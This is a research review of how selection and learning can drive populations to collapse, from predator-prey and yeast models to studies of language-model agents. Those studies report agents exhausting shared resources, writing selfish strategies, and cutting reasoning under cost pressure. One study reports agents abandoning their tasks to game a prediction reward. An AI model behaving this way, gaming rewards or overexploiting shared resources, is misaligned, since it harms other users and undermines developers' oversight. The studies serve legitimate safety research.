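A learner that depends on living prey has to keep the prey alive, and sometimes its own predators too. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (Yu and Jack, 2025) simulates three species, where A eats B, B eats C and C eats A. Hungry animals of all three species reproduce at only 2% of the normal rate. If A wiped out B, A would run out of food and die out too.

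A learning program controls how fast species A moves and how readily it eats. The program's reward is A's population density, or −1 if that density falls below 0.05. The program changes these two settings in small steps and simulates the three species after each change.

It learned to make A eat less. In the version with a high natural death rate, A's best eating rate was 0.6, compared with 1 for the other species. Seeking out prey never helped. This is because A's prey, B, also eats A's predator, C, so sparing B reduces C.

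At an eating rate of 0.5, A's density rose from 0.171 to 0.205, while C's fell from 0.171 to 0.118.

However, too much restraint is fatal. If A stops eating, B multiplies and drives C to extinction. B then has nothing to eat and A is already starving, so all three species die out. Over the range of settings that Yu and Jack explored, undereating was the main cause of collapse.

The program could learn this because after a collapse it began another episode with a random setting, and training lasted 2,000 episodes. It also set a single eating rate for the whole species. At the lower rate, 77% of A's members were in the hungriest state, compared with 74% at the higher rate, so a member that ate more would probably have had more offspring. If members could inherit different eating rates, selection among them might undo the restraint that benefits the species.

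Eating and movement rates cause collapse in this model, sometimes in combination with chance. Even a healthy mixture of the three species dies out if a finite system runs long enough. *Decoding species coexistence* (2025) reports a similar role for chance in a model with one species that learns and two that do not. All three survived in 80.9% of 1,000 simulations, and the rest ended in extinction.

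Zheng and colleagues report that learning by predators tends to stabilise simulated ecosystems, while learning by prey often causes large swings in population size and sometimes collapse.

### Feeding one's own offspring

Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist who published it in 1964, specifies when selection favours helping relatives. A gene for helping spreads when

r·b > c

Here r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success.

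*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a world without resets, with up to 2,500 agents. An agent can give a neighbour 20 units of its own energy, the amount in one plant. Each child is an almost exact copy of its single parent, so their relatedness, r, is close to 1. Feeding a child should therefore spread whenever the meal helps the child more than giving it harms the parent.

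The researchers made infancy harder in three ways: infants gained less energy from food, often failed to eat, or often failed to move. They ran 20 simulations for each setting and estimated the benefit of feeding from how much longer fed infants lived. When the benefit was larger, agents fed others more and gave more of the food to their own children. The benefit explained about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, on a logarithmic scale.

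Two further sets of runs tested why this happened. In one set, agents could not recognise their own children, and in the other, newborns appeared at random locations instead of beside their parents. Both changes weakened the pattern, but random birthplaces weakened it more, so being near relatives mattered more than recognising them.

Hamon and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism might explain restraint in their world, where a child is born on its parent's cell and can eat what the parent leaves. The feeding experiment does not test this, because its plants have a 0.3% chance per step of appearing on any empty tile, however few plants remain. Agents therefore cannot exhaust the plants, and eating less does not help the plants regrow.

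### Selection for overharvesting

*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that selection can drive such a crash. Its agents are born, die and inherit one of two ways of harvesting a renewable resource. Restrained agents never take more than the largest sustainable yield, while unrestrained agents take as much as they physically can. Agents also inherit rules about whom to attack, whom to let onto their land and whether to monitor how others harvest.

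The researchers ran the model with either one global resource stock or a separate stock on each patch of land, and kept all other settings the same. With the global stock, resources and populations always collapsed. With local stocks, restrained harvesters persisted, and rules for limiting access and monitoring users became dominant.

Zandee and colleagues divided selection into a part due to differences in success between individuals in a group and a part due to differences between groups. With the global stock, both parts favoured unrestrained harvesting, because every other group could take what a restrained group saved. With local stocks, a group could keep much of what it saved, so selection between groups favoured restraint. This outweighed selection among individuals, which still favoured taking more.

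These measurements show that selection pushed the populations with a global stock towards the behaviour that endangered them. Population growth may also have contributed, since any growing population puts more pressure on a single stock. Selection was decisive only if a population of restrained harvesters, with no unrestrained mutants, would have survived on the same global stock.

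## Do populations of language-model agents collapse when successful strategies are copied?

Populations of language-model agents can lose most of their total reward when successful strategies are copied and the agents interact in large groups. The agents do not die out in these simulations, because their number stays fixed and each game begins with a full resource. Copying is one of three causes of these losses. Some language models exhaust a shared resource before any copying occurs, and users' instructions can change behaviour as much as selection does.

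### Users who copy better-paid users

The largest experiment, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao, Leibo and Du), simulates people who each run an AI assistant and switch to whatever seems to work better for others. Three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games. Each model described a strategy in words and then translated it into a short program. The instructions used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" to ask for a Collective strategy, or words such as "opportunistic" to ask for a Selfish one. The models wrote 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, for a total of 9,216 programs. An earlier paper, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), used model-written strategies for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

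Each game lasts 20 rounds, and in each round a player either cooperates or defects. Players see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, a cooperator puts 1 into a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. A contribution of 1 returns 0.50 to the contributor in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group cooperates. Each defector keeps an extra 1 whether or not the group succeeds.
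- In the common-pool game, a group of n players harvests a stock S. A cooperator takes S/2n and a defector takes twice as much.

If a share x of the players cooperates in the common-pool game, the harvest leaves S′ = xS/2. The stock then regrows to

S_next = S′ + 2S′·(1 − S′/K)

where K is the most the environment can hold. A stock of zero is an absorbing state, since S′ and all later stocks are then zero too. Milder overharvesting also ruins the stock, only more slowly. When S is small, S_next is about 1.5xS, so the stock shrinks towards zero unless more than two thirds of the players cooperate. The smoothness of this decline does not protect the stock, because the players, like members of a PBT population, stay in the game however little they earn.

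The simulated population has 512 users, each with a type that consists of a model and an instruction. In every generation, the users play four games in random groups, and the program converts their total earnings to a score between 0 and 1. Each user then looks at one random peer and adopts that peer's type with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β·(F_peer − F_own)))

Here F is the score, and β, which sets the strength of selection, is 1. A user copies a peer with the same score 50% of the time, one who scores 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time, and one who scores 0.1 lower 47.5% of the time. Even with selection this weak, a type with a constant advantage of 0.1 would grow from 10% to 90% of the population in about 90 generations. Each condition had 100 runs of 2,000 generations.

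The model and the instruction each also have a 0.25% chance of changing at random every generation. A user who changes type draws a new program from those written for that type, so inheritance is less exact than in PBT.

### Large groups lose most of their reward

The table shows averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is total reward, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total in that game and 100% is the highest.

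| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users choosing Collective, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The percentages mean different things in the three games. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of moves that are cooperative, so players in groups of 64 contributed only 4% of the time. In the collective risk game, a group of 64 in which nobody ever cooperates would score 24%, because players waste nothing on a target the group misses. The 23% in the table therefore reflects near-total defection. In the common-pool game, 15% corresponds to about 10 units per player over the 20 rounds, where the best possible result is 42 and the worst is 4.

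The common-pool equations show why group size matters. If everyone cooperates in every round, each player earns 40. Suppose one player always defects while the rest keep cooperating. In a group of 4, the defector earns 46 and each of the others 23. In a group of 64, the defector earns 79 and each of the others still earns 39. A lone defector gains much more in the large group and barely reduces what each of the others earns, but every other player has the same incentive to defect.

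Willis, Zhao and their co-authors attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half the users choose Collective, about one in 16 random groups of 4 consists entirely of Collective users, while a group of 64 practically never does. These all-Collective groups can earn enough to keep the Collective instruction common, even if Collective users earn less than Selfish ones in mixed groups.

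This benefit does not seem to depend on a few users being lucky with their groups. When every user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, luck evened out more, but welfare in groups of 4 hardly changed, at 63%, 57% and 90%. Reciprocity may also contribute, because many of the programs respond to the number of cooperators in the previous round, and one cooperator is a quarter of a group of 4.

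The collapse in groups of 64 is a lasting loss of total reward. It is not evolutionary suicide, because all 512 users remain and a group that empties its stock starts the next game with a full stock.

### What models do before anyone copies them

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could share a resource, with no selection among the agents. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the five can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

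GPT-4o, the best model, kept the resource from running out for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 47% and GPT-4-turbo 40%, while most of the others never succeeded. Many weaker models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents had talked. Among the more successful models, removing the conversations increased overuse by 22%. Adding one newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

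Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. Every model they retested passed or failed as it had before. Among the new models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake and took almost the largest possible catch, while five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied it in the first month. Mixing the two showed how many heavy users a group can absorb:

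- With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fish lasted all 12 months in every run.
- With two GPT-4o-mini agents, they lasted 12 months in one run of three.
- With three GPT-4o-mini agents, they were gone after the first month.

The GPT-4o-mini agents did reduce their catches after the others objected, but the agents could object only after the first harvest.

Most of the models that had failed at fishing succeeded when Curvo and colleagues posed the same mathematical problem as housemates removing rubbish, so greed alone does not explain the failures. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), GovSim agents drafted rules that would remove members to save the fishery but almost never passed them.

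Newer models still exhaust shared resources under pressure. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3. Four copies of one model act as electricity users with spare power by day and too little at night. Each is told to keep its own supply running, and they cannot communicate. They share an energy reserve that replenishes fastest at a middle level and loses capacity if they drain it too far.

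The researchers kept demand constant and varied how fast the reserve replenished. When peak replenishment covered demand, all three models preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% above that peak, the agents' requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. Between rounds 5 and 7, the reserve fell below its most productive level, and the agents' supply later shrank.

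The agents could have avoided this without caring about one another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that users who each maximised only their own supply, and valued the next round at 95% of the present one, would sustain the reserve under the same rules, for instance by cutting flexible demand. The agents acted like users who give the future much less weight. Restraint would have benefited each agent that looked far enough ahead, unlike in the biological model of consumers, where it never benefited the individual.

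Models can also give too much. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five models. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total falls short of 120, every player loses all remaining savings with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when p is above it.

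Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive risk of disaster p, whether it was 0.1 or 0.9. Four also contributed when p was zero and there was no disaster to prevent. Three mostly answered correctly when asked which choice paid better at a given risk, but kept contributing the same amount. A model's cooperation with copies of itself may therefore have little to do with the incentives.

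### What instructions change

Huynh and colleagues changed the prompt to separate habit from instruction. The original wording called the shared pool a "climate account" and the loss a "disaster". A neutral version removed such language, and a third version added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40, when the risk was zero.

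| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For three of the models, one statement of the goal eliminated most of the pointless giving that remained under softer wording. Neither change had much effect on Grok 4.20.

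Instructions can also prevent depletion. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer. When Curvo and colleagues gave the same warning to GPT-4o-mini, its agents went from emptying the lake in a month to taking the largest sustainable catch for the whole year.

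The same instruction produces different levels of cooperation in different models. Willis, Zhao and their co-authors ran every program against all possible sequences of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the common-pool game, GPT's Collective strategies cooperated 67% of the time and its Selfish ones 15%. The figures for Claude were 51% and 28%, and for Gemini 33% and 12%, so Gemini's Collective strategies cooperated only slightly more than Claude's Selfish ones. With all three models, the word "collective" itself produced common-pool strategies that were closer to the Selfish ones than to the other Collective ones.

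These differences limit welfare even without copying. In common-pool groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies, welfare was only about 50%, while Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well at every group size. If every user asked for collective behaviour but chose Gemini, the population could therefore still lose about half of the attainable reward.

### What selection adds

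Varying β while holding the strategies and instructions constant shows the effect of selection. When β is near zero, users copy at random and neither instruction has an advantage. In groups of 64, welfare in the public-goods game was 19% at β = 0.25, 4% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 4. In the common-pool game, welfare fell from 24% to 15% to 8% across the same values of β. It barely changed in the collective risk game, where groups already missed the target.

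But stronger selection can also raise welfare. In common-pool groups of 4, welfare rose from 83% to 94% as β increased from 0.25 to 4, although the share of users choosing Collective fell from 61% to 12%. Gemini's Selfish strategies, which are restrained in small groups, had come to make up 87% of the population. The number of users asking for selfish behaviour would therefore have been a misleading measure of the group's welfare.

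Selection can also change behaviour when the agents do not know about it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede each question. They had no memory and learned nothing about payments or results. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that used a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

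In one market, agents earned 100 units for every answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 unit for each output token (a word or part of a word). An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote the initial average of 309 tokens per answer would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Over 25 rounds, average output fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In another market, which fined wrong answers instead, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

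A control without selection, in which the program removed and copied agents at random, ended with 67% accuracy, so rewording the prompts did not cause the fall to 10%. Diversity also fell. In eight of ten runs in the market that charged for output, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. This experiment shows selection ruining a quality that it did not reward. It was not a tragedy of the commons, because the agents did not share a resource.

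In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents donate to one another, and each gift was worth twice as much to its recipient. The half of each generation that earned more survived and passed on their strategies as advice to new agents. Pilgrim and colleagues report that in this experiment, cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5. They add that the design could not rule out a bias in how the models rewrote the strategies.

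Cooperation can survive selection when agents meet in pairs. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents whose prompts evolved for 100 generations in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation lasted in every network and language tested. An agent in a pair can respond directly to a partner that defects, while an anonymous player in a group of 64 can only stop cooperating with everyone.

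### Which agents compete for copies

The outcome of selection also depends on whether the damage an agent does affects its rivals. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed games to calculate which model would spread under the same kind of copying rule, keeping groups at six players and varying the population size.

Qwen3-235B often contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Suppose it does this in a group with five players who each contribute 20 over the game. The total is 118, 2 short of the target. If the risk is 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.2 for the Qwen player and 2 for each of the others. If these six are the whole population, the Qwen player is the most successful and the others copy it. But players in a group that reaches 120 keep 20 each, so in a population with many groups, the Qwen player's 2.2 is a low payoff.

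The calculated results followed this logic. With six agents in total, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. With 30 agents in random groups, selection at risks of 0.5 and 0.9 favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred once the population reached seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in populations of both sizes.

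This is consistent with the poor results in groups of 64. Adding groups to a population lets other groups copy the successful ones, while enlarging each group means that each member bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Separate environments protected the resource for the same reason in the earlier example of PBT policies. But random grouping does not guarantee cooperation. Huynh and colleagues cite a study from June 2026 in which selecting prompts for individual success ended in defection.

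### How far the results reach

The 512-user simulation leaves out much of what real assistants can do. Its players have only two actions, whereas a real agent could reduce its use of a shared service by 10%. They are anonymous and cannot talk, so they cannot build reputations or make agreements. Conversation helped in GovSim. Each program can react to events during a game, but nobody can rewrite it when it starts to fail. Users see their peers' earnings and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. Small models wrote the strategies with little reasoning effort, so larger models might write better ones. Better reasoning could make the strategies more far-sighted or just better at exploiting others.

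The missing experiment would let language-model agents' strategies spread by copying while a depleted resource stays depleted. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes close with a simulation in which agents harvest a resource stock that persists over time and drop out if they starve. The simple rule-based agents copy the strategies of peers with higher payoffs, but the language-model agents only read about their peers' results and decide for themselves what to change.

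## Can a coming collapse be detected in time?

Observers can sometimes detect a coming collapse in time, but no single signal is reliable. Near many tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In experiments, yeast populations recovered more slowly before they died out. But the same signs appear in populations that survive, and some collapses happen without them. Developers of trained agents can test for the danger more directly, because they can copy policies and rerun environments. They can take a behaviour that benefits an individual agent, give it to every agent, and see whether the group gains or loses.

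### Slow recovery near a fold

Critical slowing down, the slowing of recovery near a tipping point, occurs near fold bifurcations. Parvinen and Dieckmann did not calculate recovery rates for their consumer-resource model, but one can do so from their equations.

Suppose a disturbance moves the resource a small distance n from its equilibrium density N, and the consumers a small distance c from theirs, C. These distances then change at the rates

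dn/dt = N·(18/(1+N)² − 8)·n − sN·c

dc/dt = 0.9sC·n − 6C·c

The four coefficients form the Jacobian matrix. At a harvest intensity of s = 3, they are −1.05 and −2.02 in the first row and 0.77 and −1.72 in the second. The distances change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ solves

λ² − Tλ + D = 0

T is the sum of the diagonal coefficients, −1.05 − 1.72 = −2.77. D is the determinant, (−1.05)(−1.72) − (−2.02)(0.77) = 3.36. The solutions are λ = −1.38 ± 1.20i. The imaginary part means the densities oscillate on their way back. The oscillations shrink at the recovery rate, 1.38, which is the real part without its minus sign.

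At s = 4, the first coefficient has changed from −1.05 to +0.32. Because of the Allee effect, a dip in the resource now reduces the resource's own growth, and the resource recovers only because the dip also causes consumers to decline. At the fold, D reaches zero, so one solution is λ = 0 and some deviations no longer shrink.

When recovery slows, both the autocorrelation and the variance of ordinary measurements rise. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) uses a one-variable equation in which each deviation is α times the previous one plus a new random shock. The number α is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, and it approaches 1 as recovery slows. If the shocks have variance σ², the deviations have variance σ²/(1 − α²), which rises from 1.3σ² when α = 0.5 to 5.3σ² when α = 0.9.

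The next table gives the corresponding values for the consumer-resource model. The last two columns assume small random shocks of constant strength to the resource.

| Harvest intensity s | Recovery rate | Time until a tenth of the deviation remains | Variance of the resource, relative to s = 3 | Autocorrelation, one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3.5 | 1.02 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
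| 4 | 0.57 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.47 |
| 4.2 | 0.33 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 0.73 |
| 4.28 | 0.15 | 15.5 | 96 | 0.96 |

The last row is only rough, because the unstable equilibrium is then so close that even small shocks can push the resource past it.

An alarm set to go off when the recovery rate falls to half its value at s = 3 would do so near s = 3.9, when a population evolving in steps of 0.1 is four steps from destruction. An alarm set to go off only when the rate nears zero would be useless, because the rate is still about 0.13 when s is within a thousandth of the boundary, and a single mutant can carry the population across it, from 4.2 to 4.3.

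### Yeast near a tipping point

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested these predictions in living populations of yeast grown in table sugar. The cells share the food they release from the sugar, so sparse cultures grow more slowly, which is an Allee effect. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh food. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved one part in 750 and discarded the rest, which acts like a daily death rate.

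They located the stable and unstable equilibria at eight dilution factors by starting cultures at many densities. At factors between 500 and 1,600, dense cultures survived and sparse ones died out. At higher factors, every culture died out. They also gave some stable cultures a one-day salt shock. Those at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones died.

The researchers then followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days after they settled. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, began to rise around a dilution factor of 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. Beyond a factor of 1,200, the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. The lopsidedness of the fluctuations, another proposed signal, did not change systematically.

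These are good conditions for finding a signal. The researchers held each culture's environment constant, compared cultures with one another and had dozens of copies of each. Someone monitoring a fishery has only one population, in a changing environment. Greater dilution, not evolution, brought the yeast closer to the fold, so the experiment tests the signal but not evolutionary suicide. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* puts the tipping point for such yeast at a dilution factor of about 1,505 and reports that, even in the laboratory, noise increasingly obscures the signal close to that point, where it matters most.

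In a second experiment, Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (*Dynamics of a Producer-Freeloader Ecosystem on the Brink of Collapse*, 2014) added yeast that live off their neighbours' enzymes. The densities of the two strains spiral towards an equilibrium. The researchers tracked 30 replicates of the mixture at each of eight dilution factors from 50 to 1,600 and estimated how much of a deviation from that equilibrium remained after one day. About 83% remained at a factor of 1,333, and the share approached 100% just before the mixtures collapsed, as the theory predicts.

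Measurements of either strain alone were less dependable signs of a coming collapse. The number of producers rose as conditions worsened and was highest near the tipping point, because the freeloaders competing with them became scarcer. Anyone counting only producers would have thought the culture was thriving. The coefficient of variation rose sharply in both strains, but Chen and colleagues found no significant increase in either strain's recovery time or autocorrelation.

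The choice of variable to track matters because, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a variable's correlations give warning only if it strongly reflects the particular combination of changes that is slowing down. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point.

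### Measuring the trait itself

When evolution moves a population towards a boundary, the evolving trait is the most direct thing to measure. In the consumer-resource model, harvest intensity can rise by 17%, from 3 to 3.5, while the number of consumers falls by only 2%. A steady change in the trait shows which way the population is moving, but calculating the remaining distance requires knowing where the boundary is.

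Evidence from real populations is thin. *Network resilience* (2020) reports that the ages and sizes at which cod matured changed significantly before fished populations collapsed, and it lists trait variation among the useful signals. But fishing also removed cod directly, so the change may have accompanied the collapse without causing it.

Traits can also determine where the tipping point lies. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, modelled a population with an Allee effect under rising environmental stress. The population collapses when stress exceeds 1.95 if it cannot evolve, or 2.2 if it can evolve and has time to adapt.

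The population survived when stress rose to 2.0 over 100 days but collapsed when it rose to the same level over 50 days, although 2.0 is below the threshold of 2.2. Populations with more genetic variation in the trait adapted faster and could survive the faster change. A useful forecast would therefore need the trait's average, its variation and the speed of environmental change.

### When the signals mislead

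*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperatures from ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five colonies, which eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites, and they survived. Variance and autocorrelation in temperature often rose in the collapsing colonies, as theory predicts, but they also gave false alarms by rising in the surviving ones.

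The researchers scored how well each signal separated the groups. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsed colony shows a stronger warning trend than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

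Watching for a fall in the average worked better than either sign of slow recovery, but still not well. Each group had only five colonies, so every score rests on just 25 pairs and is imprecise. Temperature is also an imperfect stand-in for the number of bees, because in some hives it stayed stable while the colony shrank.

Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony whose foragers die at a slowly increasing rate. One year of data gave no lasting significant signal, no matter how often they sampled. With records covering up to 10,000 days, a signal appeared after about 1,600 days, far longer than a beekeeper could wait.

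In that simulation, the colony shrinks smoothly to zero without a fold, yet its recovery still slows. An observer therefore cannot use slowing to determine which kind of boundary is ahead. The difference matters because evolutionary suicide usually requires a sudden boundary. Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when no boundary is near, for example when outside disturbances become larger or more persistent.

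Chance can cause a collapse well before a fold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes collapses that occur when conditions cross a threshold from those caused by random shocks or rapid change, and associates critical slowing down with the first kind. In the consumer-resource model at s = 4.2, the typical fluctuation is 3.3 times as large as at s = 3, while the gap between the stable and unstable resource levels is only 23% as wide. A shock could therefore destroy the resource even though the equilibrium still exists. The signals indicate that the population is vulnerable, but not when a shock will come.

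Evolution can also be too fast for reliable measurement. If mutants with s = 4.3 are replacing residents with s = 4.2, they take about 55 units of time to grow from half of the consumers to 83%, the share at which the equilibrium disappears. When they make up half, a deviation from equilibrium takes about four units to shrink to 37% of its size. An observer would see only about a dozen such recoveries in that time, too few to estimate their speed well while it is changing.

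A population can look stable even after its equilibrium has disappeared. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* found that a modeled system of people, resources and biodiversity could stay near its former equilibrium and then collapse rapidly, with no recent disturbance to explain the collapse.

When extinction comes through cycles or chaos, changes in the size and period of the fluctuations are a better warning than a gradual decline, which Parvinen and Dieckmann say observers cannot rely on. In their model without deaths from crowding, there is little time to notice these changes, because the populations die out at a value of s less than 1% above the one at which oscillations begin.

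Recovery rates in that version of the model are also misleading. Calculated as before, the rate rises from 0.05 at s = 0.15 to 0.24 at s = 0.19, so the system seems to become safer as it evolves towards extinction. The rate falls only after that, to 0.16 at s = 0.20 and 0.01 at s = 0.22, just before the oscillations begin.

### Warning signals in training

Most tests of warning signals in AI training involve a single learner whose reward collapses. *RAGEN* (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. The spread of rewards and the entropy of the output, a measure of how varied it is, often became unstable before average reward fell. But in one puzzle task, the spread and the average collapsed together near step 10, so the spread gave no early warning.

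Behaviour can change before reward does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which the agent's strategy broke down about 15 training steps before its reward did. It recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when the number of turns per episode exceeds 1.5 times its usual level, though this threshold may not suit other tasks.

A stricter test is to fix the rule in advance and count false alarms. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents that earned extra reward for predicting what happened next. Some of them stopped doing their tasks and became predictable. Using four runs that had collapsed, the researchers set an alarm to go off when entropy had declined, prediction was nearly perfect and episodes were close to their maximum length. On new runs, it detected all three collapses of this kind, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm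 in eleven healthy runs. Early detection mattered because none of the attempts to recover a collapsed agent worked.

Plausible warning signs can also fail to predict collapse in training. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) examined learners whose estimates of future reward can grow out of control. Rapid early growth in these estimates helped identify the runs that would fail soonest. The share of inactive units in the network, which researchers often monitor for signs of trouble, predicted failure no better than chance.

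Almost no studies test such signals in populations of learning agents, and theorists disagree about whether slowing should appear there. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) predicts that disagreement between adaptive agents becomes more variable and more persistent before their coordination breaks down. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues that in one class of learning models, diversity collapses abruptly, without slowing. Neither prediction concerns the loss of a shared resource.

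The closest experiment, in *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), prompted GPT-4o agents and did not train them. The agents worked in factories, shared with or attacked one another, and left the population if they ran out of resources. In some communities, prompts told half of the agents to reject a value such as benevolence. The researchers used daily changes in population to estimate a stable size and a lower, unstable size below which the community shrank.

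In unaltered communities, the two sizes were 19 agents apart, and the day-to-day autocorrelation was 0.985. When half of the agents rejected benevolence, the gap narrowed to 5.4 and the autocorrelation rose to 0.993. When half rejected tradition, the gap widened to 21.4 and the autocorrelation fell to 0.958. By both measures, the communities where half rejected benevolence were the most fragile and those where half rejected tradition were the least.

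The autocorrelations are weak evidence of slow recovery. A value of 0.985 implies that a deviation takes 66 days to shrink to 37% of its size, and 0.993 implies 142 days, but the simulations lasted only 50 or 100 days. A community still growing towards its stable size could produce similar values. Zhang and colleagues also compared communities with different prompts rather than following one community as its agents changed.

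In games that reset, there may also be no equilibrium to fluctuate around. In Harvest, for example, greedy agents strip the orchard before it can settle. Developers could measure recovery more directly by freezing the policies, removing a tenth of the apples and timing their regrowth in a long episode. No study has yet shown whether this would give useful warning.

### Comparing private and total gain

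A more direct test asks whether a change that benefits the few agents that make it harms the group once every agent makes it. The developers run the same environment three times:

1. They freeze the current policies and record each agent's reward and the resource stock.
2. They give a changed policy to a few agents and measure how much those agents gain.
3. They give the changed policy to every agent and measure how the total changes.

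If a changed policy benefits the few agents that adopt it but lowers the group's total, selection on individual reward favours a change that harms the group. In the consumer-resource model, the change could be a 0.1 increase in harvest intensity. The private gain is then the growth rate of a rare mutant with the higher intensity, and the total is the number of consumers the resource can support.

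| Current harvest intensity | Private gain of a rare mutant | Number of consumers if all change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.076 | rises by 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.061 | rises by 0.2% |
| 3.1 | 0.059 | falls by 0.1% |
| 3.5 | 0.051 | falls by 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.039 | falls by 5.5% |
| 4.2 | 0.033 | falls to zero |

The signs are opposite from about s = 3.1, long before the fold at 4.283. The warning comes closer to the collapse when the number of harvesters is fixed, as in PBT, because the total harvest also peaks near s = 3.1 but the resource disappears at the lower limit of 3.50 calculated earlier.

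Testing larger changes gives earlier warning. At s = 2, a small increase benefits both the mutant and the group, so testing it gives no warning. A mutant with s = 4.3 would also do very well among these residents, but a population of only such mutants would die out. Developers could therefore test exaggerated versions of the behaviour that selection currently favours.

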